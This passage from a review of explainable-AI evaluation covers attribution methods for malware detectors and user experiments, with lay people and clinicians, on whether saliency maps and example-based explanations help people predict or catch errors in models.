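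A more serious weakness is that the results include no random ranking, so readers cannot tell whether SHAP's 0.891 on Drebin+ is better than chance. The test also measures little on benign files. Warnecke and colleagues found that a few features make a file look malicious while many make it look benign, so zeroing features of a benign file seldom changes the verdict.

Another measure might also rank the methods differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses three measures that can differ on which of two explanations is more faithful. Some measures favour certain methods by design. For example, Sarpong and Commey point out that methods that satisfy completeness automatically pass a test of whether attributions add up to the change in output.

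Warnecke and colleagues measured sparsity by scaling each explanation's scores to lie between −1 and 1 and recording how closely they clustered around zero. For one malicious app tested on Damd, LRP gave 14 instructions a scaled score above 0.2, few enough for an analyst to check, while LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a score that high.

However, having fewer high scores does not make an attribution more faithful. If the largest score is scaled to 1, the area under the sparsity curve is 1 minus the average size of the scaled scores, and a larger area counts as better. For the earlier function 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ with every input at 1, the correct attribution, (4, 3, 2, 1), has an area of 0.375, while the exaggerated attribution (100, 3, 2, 1) has an area of 0.735. The two attributions tie on descriptive accuracy because they rank the features in the same order, so the two criteria together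 would select the wrong one.

### Empty explanations, repeated runs and speed

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA had trouble explaining some inputs. They learn from altered copies of a file and need the detector to put some of those copies in the opposite class. Warnecke and colleagues found that 5 per cent of the copies could be enough, but only about a third of benign apps on Drebin+ and 2.8 per cent on Damd reached that level. For one app that Drebin+ classified as benign, SHAP gave every feature a score of 0. These scores may correctly reflect that none of SHAP's changes altered the verdict, but they do not help an analyst understand why the app passed.

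These three methods were also unstable. On every system, two runs on the same input shared on average fewer than half of their top features, and two SHAP runs on Damd shared less than 1 per cent. The gradient, integrated gradients and LRP involve no random sampling, so they give the same result every time. The comparison disadvantaged LIME and LEMNA because they used only 500 altered copies per input, even for apps with hundreds of thousands of instructions.

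LRP took about 0.01 seconds per app on Damd, while LEMNA averaged nearly 12 minutes and needed about an hour for the largest app. Warnecke and colleagues concluded from earlier research that attackers can manipulate explanations, but they found it difficult to say how serious the threat was for security systems.

"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" recommends integrated gradients and LRP when the network's weights are available, and LIME when they are not. Another option is to train a substitute network on the detector's outputs and explain the substitute with LRP. The substitute's top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70 per cent on Drebin+ and 55 per cent on Mimicus+, so an analyst who used the substitute would get three to five of the ten features wrong.

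Integrated gradients and LRP did well on several systems and criteria, so the case for them is reasonably strong. But only one of the criteria measures faithfulness, and it uses a single kind of removal test.

### Checks on Android malware

LIME looked better in a comparison that left out gradient methods and LRP. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) tested LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that produce if-then rules, Anchor and LORE. Most of the tests used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, so the results are only indirect evidence about neural networks. The detectors used 295 features, such as permissions and function calls.

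The average similarity between the methods' top features was below 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical. For one malicious app, permission to read text messages counted towards the "malicious" label under LIME and against it under SHAP. Both scores could be correct measures of different things, but an analyst who saw only the two lists could not reconcile them.

Fan and colleagues then retrained the forests with 98, 99, 100 or 101 trees, which barely changed the forests' own rankings of important features. Explanations from LIME and SHAP stayed about 85 per cent similar, while LEMNA's similarity was below 40 per cent. Warnecke and colleagues had found LIME and SHAP much less stable across repeated runs on a single network. The number of features does not explain the difference, because LIME and SHAP were also unstable on Mimicus+, which has only 135. The two studies used different types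 of model and may also have used different sampling settings.

Another test used malware families, groups of apps with the same malicious behaviour. A good method should give similar explanations within a family and different ones across families. The table gives the average similarity of the top five features across 36 families.

| Method | Same family | Different families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
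| LIME | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| SHAP | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 |
| Anchor | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.271 |
| LORE | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 |

The test assumes that a classifier recognises every member of a family by the same features, which need not be true.

Finally, Fan and colleagues reversed the value of each top feature, so that a permission the app requested became one it did not request, and vice versa. Reversing LIME's features changed the verdict most often, and reversing LEMNA's changed it least often. The test may favor LIME, which also works by changing features and observing the output. LEMNA's poor results are stronger evidence against it, because it also did badly in the comparison by Warnecke and colleagues, even though its designers intended it for security.

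### Expert reviews of PDF and log explanations

In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect malicious PDFs from the same 135 features as Mimicus+ and ranked the features with eight methods. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave identical lists of ten features, starting with the average position of images in the file. LIME's list started with a count of JavaScript elements, and occlusion's list started with the time zone of the creation date.

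The list from integrated gradients did not include JavaScript, although JavaScript counts had dominated the explanations of malicious files on Mimicus+. Both results could be faithful, because two networks trained on similar data can rely on different features and the baselines may also have differed.

A malware expert with more than ten years' experience reviewed the lists and would use only methods that ranked the image positions first. This is a judgement of plausibility, so if the network really relied on the creation date, the expert would reject the faithful list. The expert was also interested in a feature of the author's name that SHAP had ranked fifth, which the expert had never considered a sign of malware. It could be a real sign of malware or a quirk of the dataset, and the list doesn't show which.

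Bhusal and colleagues also showed a log analyst the explanations for ten system events that a network had flagged as abnormal. Three of seven methods gave the highest score to the first event, the receipt of a block of data. The analyst thought this event should not have been chosen. A counterfactual method gave a simpler explanation, that the next event was an error where a successful verification would have been normal. Bhusal and colleagues rated the explanations' agreement with expert knowledge as low for the logs and medium for the PDFs, but they used one expert per task, which is too few to generalise from.

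### Why SHAP cannot show that a detector learned malicious behaviour

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, argue that SHAP values alone cannot show that a detector has learned the right thing, although analysts often treat them as evidence that it has. The problem begins with the choice of what replaces a missing feature. Replacing features independently can combine one program's readable text with another's byte counts, a combination no real program would have.

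The conditional approach avoids such combinations but can credit features that the detector ignores, as in the earlier example with two identical features. Mohseni and colleagues proved that if m features carry the same information and the detector uses only one, each receives 1/m of the credit. With four such features, a score of 0.8 is split into four scores of 0.2, three of which go to features the detector ignores.

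The score of an ignored feature can even change sign when the data change. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for packed programs and 0 for others, and ignores a second feature, R. The conditional SHAP value of R is then

½ × (average output for programs with the same value of R − average output for all programs)

If half of all programs are packed, but 80 per cent of programs with R are packed, then R receives an attribution of ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. If only 20 per cent of programs with R are packed, its attribution is −0.15, even though the detector is the same.

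Mohseni and colleagues also added exact copies of 20 features to EMBER-2018, a public dataset of Windows programs. With LightGBM, a tree-based detector, the original features lost 49.5 per cent of their SHAP scores, close to the predicted 50 per cent. With XGBoost, another tree-based detector, the losses varied widely as the researchers added more copies.

The close match is weaker evidence than it seems. Mohseni and colleagues say they kept the detector fixed, but they explain the results by how the trees select between a feature and its copies, and that selection happens during training. If the detector was retrained, it could be using the copies, and SHAP would then be right to credit them. The proofs do not depend on this experiment.

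Their main conclusion also holds for a perfectly faithful attribution. Such an attribution can correctly show that a detector responds to the randomness of a program's bytes, but deciding whether that randomness indicates malice or only packing requires knowledge of programs and of how the dataset was collected.

### Artefacts in security datasets

Explanations are useful for finding artefacts, features that help a detector on a particular dataset but have little to do with security. Warnecke and colleagues found that Mimicus+ used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document. It also relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88 per cent of malicious files and about 6 per cent of benign ones. JavaScript is a sensible warning sign, but an attacker could avoid or disguise it. Drebin+ treated the combination of a touchscreen, a launcher entry and internet access as a sign of a benign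 app, although these are also common in malware. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons and brackets.

Some explanations did point to malicious behaviour. The permission to send text messages scored highly on Drebin+, and some Android malware makes money by secretly texting premium numbers. For the GoldDream family on Damd, LRP and integrated gradients highlighted the code that intercepts messages and calls.

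In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to estimate how much two networks relied on slack bytes, the unused space between sections of a Windows program. They tested 210 benign and 210 malicious programs and calculated each region's share of the squared attribution scores.

| Network | Programs | Slack bytes | Program code |
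|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 26% | 54% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 9% | 51% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 41% | 48% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 11% | 55% |

The high shares for benign programs are suspicious, but longer regions can receive more relevance because they contain more bytes. Changing the slack bytes and rerunning the networks would be a more direct test.

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, studied the effect of packing by training detectors on six datasets. All the malware was packed, while the share of packed benign programs rose from none to all across the datasets. They explained each detector with a surrogate, a simple decision tree trained to imitate it, instead of an attribution method. When no benign programs were packed, the top feature was usually a short byte sequence left by a compiler. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs but in fewer than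 400 of the malicious ones. Once the data included packed benign programs, fragments of digital certificates became the main cue and remained so when every program was packed.

Mohammed and Zhang classed 85 to 90 per cent of the important features as artefacts, a figure that depends on their judgement of what counts as an artefact. A valid certificate is reasonable evidence that a program is legitimate, but these detectors received only fragments of bytes, which do not show that a certificate is valid. The results for XGBoost were similar. On EMBER, the surrogate relied almost entirely on one or two features, but these were different in each of three runs, so the surrogate may have been too simple to describe the detector.

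An artefact that one model uses may not affect another. *Trouble With Time* (2026) used SHAP to study a classifier that had learned from artefacts in programs' compile timestamps, which record when a program was built. It then compared the SHAP scores with the outputs of the original malware detectors for the same dataset, EMBER2024. For all but one group of features, the correlations ranged from negative to positive, so they gave no consistent evidence that the detectors used the same information.

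The most convincing explanations are checked against the programs themselves. In *To believe or not to believe*, Chen, Yagemann and Downing (2019) recorded what a PDF reader did while opening files and turned each recording into an image for a neural network. LIME highlighted several spots in the image for a malicious file. The researchers traced these back to the reader's instructions and found the same call repeated several hundred times in code that processes TIFF images, where the reader had a known vulnerability. The pattern appeared in every recording from that malware family and in none of the benign ones, including those of documents with TIFF images that the researchers made as a control.

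LIME was less helpful for another network, which classified programs with 94 per cent accuracy from the order of their calls to Windows functions. LIME highlighted large areas full of ordinary calls, such as those for finding the next file in a folder, and the researchers could not tell why the network had reached its decisions.

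## Experiments with people who are not specialists

The following experiments measured what people could do with explanations, whereas in the malware studies researchers and a few experts judged explanations by reading them. Most participants were students or members of the public. Some had technical training, but the tasks did not require professional knowledge of the cases.

### Predicting a network from LRP maps

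*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested LRP with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether an image network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, they studied 12 similar photographs from the training data and the network's results on them. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported an animal that was not there in three.

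Half the participants saw LRP maps next to the examples. Half, chosen independently, saw bar charts of the network's scores for its top ten labels. This made four groups, which saw only maps, only scores, both or neither. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph, so to benefit from the maps, participants had to learn something general about the network and apply it to a new case.

Participants with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without (p = 0.045). This is modest evidence of a small benefit, because the gain is less than one photograph in 14 and the p-value is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The network classified 10 of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, so always answering "yes" would have scored 71 per cent. The bar charts had no significant effect, and participants' confidence was similar in all four groups.

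The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, made up 83.9 per cent of the answers from people with maps and 54.6 per cent from people without. Those with maps mentioned background and colour less often. This could be a disadvantage, because a network may respond to the brightness or contrast of a whole picture, which a map cannot show. Knowing that legs matter is also not enough to predict how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden.

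Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in only 42.9 per cent, because the researchers had deliberately included many errors. When the network was wrong, participants' accuracy was below chance. When the network had missed the animal, the maps helped little because they highlighted almost nothing. The experiment was not designed to compare accuracy on different kinds of error, and it covered only two animals, one network and one LRP rule.

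LRP maps pick out parts of a picture that people find informative. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) uncovered photographs piece by piece, starting with the most relevant regions, and asked participants to name the object. Maps from LRP and occlusion worked about as well as maps made by people. But participants could recognise the object without knowing anything about the classifier, so this result is compatible with the small benefit for prediction.

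### Judging whether the network is right

In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) showed 139 participants photographs, each with its true label and one type of explanation. Participants judged whether the network had classified each photograph correctly, without seeing its answer. For every type of explanation, each person judged four photographs, two of which the network had classified correctly. One type of explanation was confidence scores, which were numbers showing how strongly the network favoured its top three answers.

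| Explanation | Correct judgements | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 69.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.3% | 78.4% | 42.1% |
| LRP | 58.3% | 74.8% | 41.7% |
| SHAP | 55.8% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| LIME | 54.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.2% | 56.1% | 50.4% |

With LRP, people thought the network was right in 74.8 per cent of the cases where it was, but also in 58.3 per cent of those where it was wrong. SHAP's maps made people doubt the network almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP helped people most to question the network, but someone who always answered "wrong" would also have caught every error without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

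All six averages were significantly above 50 per cent. But the experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much the maps added to what people could judge from the photograph and label alone.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, included such a comparison. They showed 320 lay participants a photograph, the network's label and its confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw one of four explanations:

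- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's score high
- a map of the most eye-catching object, made without reference to the network being explained
- the three most similar training images with the predicted label, known as nearest neighbours

Half of the participants judged labels for everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other half judged dog breeds. The table gives the average accuracy.

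| Shown in addition to the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM and highlighting the eye-catching object. The three kinds of map did not differ significantly, even though one of them ignored the network, so there is no sign that people benefited from the information Grad-CAM gave about the network.

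On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or nearest neighbours than with the confidence score alone. They also did slightly worse with Grad-CAM, but that difference was not significant, so the experiment does not show that every kind of heatmap makes people do worse. Most participants knew little about dog breeds. A heatmap typically highlighted a broad part of the dog's body, and the neighbours could be dogs of a very similar breed, which made a wrong label look believable.

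The mix of photographs also affected these results. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the photograph slightly to make the network mislabel it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any of the dog-breed groups. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions. On this measure, people shown nearest neighbours judged 82.9 per cent of dog labels correctly, compared with 81.1 per cent for a program that accepted any label with a high enough confidence score. People shown heatmaps, or only the score, did worse than the program. Nearest neighbours therefore helped with ordinary dog photographs, although they reduced accuracy in the full test.

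### When maps help people predict

The benefit of a map depends on what people need to learn from it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested in three scenarios whether maps help people learn to predict a network's output. They recruited 1,150 online workers and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 in each scenario. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They did this three times, with different images each time. Each group studied images with maps from one of six methods, with control maps or with no maps. Nobody saw maps during the tests.

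In the first scenario, a network used the background, such as snow or grass, to distinguish huskies from wolves. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that people could not easily tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified.

The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

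| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, people predicted the husky network correctly 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent without maps. This 20-point gain is far larger than the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found with LRP, but the husky network followed a simple rule that a highlighted patch of snow revealed. The plain gradient was one of the least useful methods for the husky network but among the best for leaves, and no method helped with foxes.

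Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which parts of an image influence a network's decision but not which features of those parts matter. For example, a highlighted ear does not show whether the network responds to the ear's width or its pointed tip. To test this, they used software to estimate how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes in each pair would look to a person. Maps were less useful when the estimated similarity was higher, and it was very high for the foxes under every method. The explanation is plausible, but with only three pairs of classes, other differences between the scenarios could have produced the same pattern.

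### Placebo explanations

People who see explanations may do better because they have more to look at and pay closer attention. Colin and colleagues tested this with a placebo group, whose maps highlighted visually conspicuous areas without using the network. These maps gave little or no benefit in any scenario, so extra attention is unlikely to explain the gains from Grad-CAM and the other successful methods.

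Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting fake reviews, in which highlighting words increased people's trust in the model's predictions even when the words were random.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online workers to compare two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants saw bar charts of feature importance for each model and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in real use. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer. The experiment included a placebo, which changed how the results looked.

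Some participants saw SHAP values, and others saw the weights of a simple linear model, either ridge or lasso. The placebo group saw random importances in the same kind of chart. The dense version of the data had 19 numerical features, and the sparse version had eight more, most of them categorical.

| Correct choices | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse data | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
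| Dense data | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| Both | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

On sparse data, SHAP's 69.5 per cent is almost 20 points above guessing but only 9 points above the placebo. Participants did better with the placebo's random charts than with the true weights of the linear models. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants without useful information chose the model with the smaller error displayed on the screen. This would have given the right answer for six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones, which closely matches the placebo results. Without a placebo group, the researchers would have credited SHAP with information that came from elsewhere on the screen.

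The comparison between SHAP and the linear models is less clear because the ridge and lasso charts showed the models' own weights, whereas SHAP explained a separate model. Differences between the models may therefore have affected the results. The number of features shown had no detectable effect, but the difficulty of the choice varied greatly from listing to listing.

### Following advice that is wrong

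In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people decide whether to follow an AI's advice. They compared feature scores from LIME with example-based explanations, which showed the two most similar training cases with the AI's predictions and the correct answers.

The 26 participants judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a biography described. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then decided them again after seeing the AI's prediction, which came with one kind of explanation for half the cases and the other kind for the rest. The AI was right in 62.5 per cent of the cases. Participants thought aloud in the second round so that the researchers could study their reasoning as well as their answers.

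| Task | Alone | AI with feature scores | AI with similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Participants were more accurate with similar examples than they or the AI had been alone. Both examples and feature scores improved decisions when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, participants did worse with feature scores than they had alone, but not with examples. The drop with feature scores was significant for professions (p < 0.01) and less certain for incomes (p = 0.09).

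The difference was clearest in profession cases where participants were right at first and the AI was wrong. Participants kept the right answer in 7 of 17 of these cases when they saw feature scores, compared with 15 of 20 when they saw examples. Some who saw feature scores said they were unsure and deferred to the AI, while others found the highlighted words meaningless but still accepted the AI's prediction.

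Participants could often see from the examples that the AI had misclassified similar cases, which warned them that it might be wrong again. In this experiment, the AI was always wrong about a case when it had been wrong about both examples. Participants could recognize these errors because the examples included the correct answers, which LIME's scores do not provide.

The experiment had no group that saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Overreliance with feature scores could therefore have come from the prediction itself, though Chen and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which feature-based explanations increased overreliance compared with predictions alone. The comparison between feature scores and examples is fairer because both came with a prediction. But the sample was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and the researchers call their statistical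 analysis exploratory. They also cite an experiment in which examples did worse than feature scores.

### Whether automated scores predict human benefit

Experiments with people take time and money, so researchers often use automated scores to choose attribution methods and assume that better scores mean more helpful explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues compared each map's localisation score, which measures how well the map matches a box drawn around the object, with the share of people who judged the photograph's label correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so the scores accounted for at most about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In the other three combinations of map and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

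These scores measure plausibility, so the result does not show whether faithful maps help. The comparison also included only photographs that the network had classified correctly, and maps could matter more when the network is wrong.

Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score, which measures how fast the output falls as high-scoring pixels are removed. The relation was weak and may even have been negative, and some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. This may be because faithful maps don't help people, or because deletion measures faithfulness poorly, as the tests with unfamiliar inputs suggest.

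Kares and colleagues compared three attribution methods using automated scores and people's performance and opinions. Their 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and about half had no experience with attribution maps. For each of 12 classes, such as ostriches, participants saw three images with maps. They estimated how often the network classified images of that class correctly, then predicted which of six other images it would get right. The table includes two of the seven automated scores.

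| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 3.98 | 0.127 | 0.901 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 3.91 | 0.069 | 0.850 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 3.87 | 0.128 | 0.874 |

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automated measures, although its maps barely change when researchers randomise a network's weights. People estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with the other two methods, but satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may have come partly from its display, which placed the heatmap over a clearly visible photograph. As in the quality-tester study, every group saw maps, so the benefit of seeing a map rather than none is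 unknown.

Within each group, automated scores were not consistently related to human estimates. For Guided Backpropagation and LIME, estimates were more accurate on classes with better deletion scores. But for LIME, estimates were less accurate on classes with better insertion scores. For Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, estimates were more accurate where localisation was better, a more encouraging result than Nguyen and colleagues found.

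These associations are based on only 12 classes. The statistical models accounted for differences between participants but not for some classes being harder to judge, so the associations are probably less certain than the models indicate.

### Changing only the correctness of the explanation

Real attribution methods differ in appearance and detail as well as faithfulness, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of faithfulness on users. Baer, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026) by making explanations of known correctness for a simulated AI.

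The 200 participants saw wavy curves that the AI supposedly classified as A or B. Each curve contained a peak for class A or a valley for class B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap showed where the deciding feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

Each participant saw explanations at only one level of correctness. At 100 per cent, the highlighted area covered the whole deciding feature. At the lower levels, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the feature. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same. The last column shows how many participants could describe the rule afterwards.

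| Correctness | Average accuracy (guessing = 50%) | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100 per cent. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive because the data were compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of 15 points. Accuracy did not drop significantly between 70 and 55 per cent, and the data ruled out a drop of 10 points or more.

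Baer and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold below which further loss of correctness makes little difference. However, people at 70 per cent correctness were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The data do not show that further loss would be harmless in an easier task.

The experiment is good evidence that large errors in an explanation can prevent people from learning how a model works. It also shows that correct explanations are not enough, because with fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80 per cent of the outputs correctly, while many others stayed near chance. A few described only the heatmap when asked what the AI looked for, so they may never have studied the curve underneath.

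Every group received explanations, so the poor results at 70 and 55 per cent could mean either that the heatmaps didn't help or that they drew attention away from the right place. The simulated AI also followed a single simple rule and never made mistakes. With a real model, a faithful explanation might reveal faulty reasoning, which people would have to recognise as faulty.

### Feeling that one understands

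Researchers still use people's ratings as evidence that explanations are good. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision each rated 60 maps on whether the map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems, not whether people understood the model.

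Baer and colleagues found that as explanations became less correct, participants' perceived understanding fell more slowly than their actual understanding. With fully correct explanations, 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This share fell to 40 per cent when explanations were 70 per cent correct and to 37 per cent when they were 55 per cent correct, although both of these groups predicted little better than chance.

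When explanations were fully correct, ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy, from 0.28 to 0.43. At lower levels of correctness, most correlations were near zero. Even with correct explanations, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among people who predicted less than 80 per cent of outputs correctly. Ratings were thus least informative for the people who most needed help, though these subgroups were small. Answers to the five rating questions correlated strongly with one another, at 0.65 to 0.83, so they may mostly have measured one general impression of the explanations.

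Participants in Kares and colleagues' experiment were also overconfident. Before the main task, 96 per cent agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. They then got 37 to 40 per cent of their predictions wrong.

Predicting a model's output is a better test because people can fail it, but it does not measure every part of understanding. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80 per cent of the outputs from fully correct explanations, only 12 could describe the model's rule. Nine described a wrong rule, and two gave none. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, while others may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words.

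## Experiments on expert tasks in medicine, fraud review and security

Experts know the subject they are judging, unlike most participants in the previous experiments. If a pneumonia detector highlights a patient's bones, a radiologist has reason to doubt its answer, whereas a lay person may accept it. Explanations might therefore help experts catch a model's errors even if they rarely help anyone else.

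Testing whether explanations affect overreliance requires cases where the model is wrong and a comparison group that sees the model's output without explanations. Many experiments lack one or the other. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, all the advice was correct. Participants who always accepted it would have made no errors, so the experiment could not detect overreliance.

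### Clinicians shown biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) met both requirements. Its 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

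The clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent, and the table shows the change from that baseline.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
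|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). They may have helped somewhat, but the interval excludes a complete reversal of the harm.

The fault was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians knew enough medicine to see that bone density does not cause respiratory failure, yet most of the harm remained. They may not have recognised what the highlighted region meant, or may have trusted the prediction anyway. Radiologists, who read X-rays every day, might have done better.

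### Marked regions and typical examples

A 2022 experiment with 220 US physicians compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest X-rays. The group included 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. A simulated AI assistant advised them on eight cases, correctly in six and incorrectly in two. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

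| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was correct. When it was incorrect, the difference was not significant, but each person saw only two such cases, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Faster agreement saves time when the advice is right but risks overreliance when it is wrong. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how confident the physicians felt or how useful they found the advice, so they may not have noticed that the explanations influenced them.

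When the advice was incorrect, physicians got about three quarters of the diagnoses wrong. Every physician saw explanations, so this figure combines the effect of the explanations with the effect of the advice. Radiologists prepared the boxes and examples by hand, so the experiment provides evidence about how to present an explanation, not about whether any attribution method is faithful.

Typical examples did not protect physicians from bad advice, although similar cases had protected lay people in the experiment on incomes and professions. The similar cases showed the AI's past errors, whereas a typical X-ray only shows what the suggested disease looks like.

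### Confidence and accuracy in melanoma diagnosis

An explanation in a specialist's own terms might work better than a highlighted region. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect features that dermatologists look for, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. The network diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it finds at least two such features. Its explanation names the features and outlines them, whereas an attribution map would show only their location.

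The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians in three phases: without AI, with the network's diagnosis, and with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on harmless moles.

| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
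| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis significantly improved clinicians' accuracy, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further (p = 0.34). With explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12 per cent and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18 per cent. These increases are not improvements in themselves, because accuracy hardly changed.

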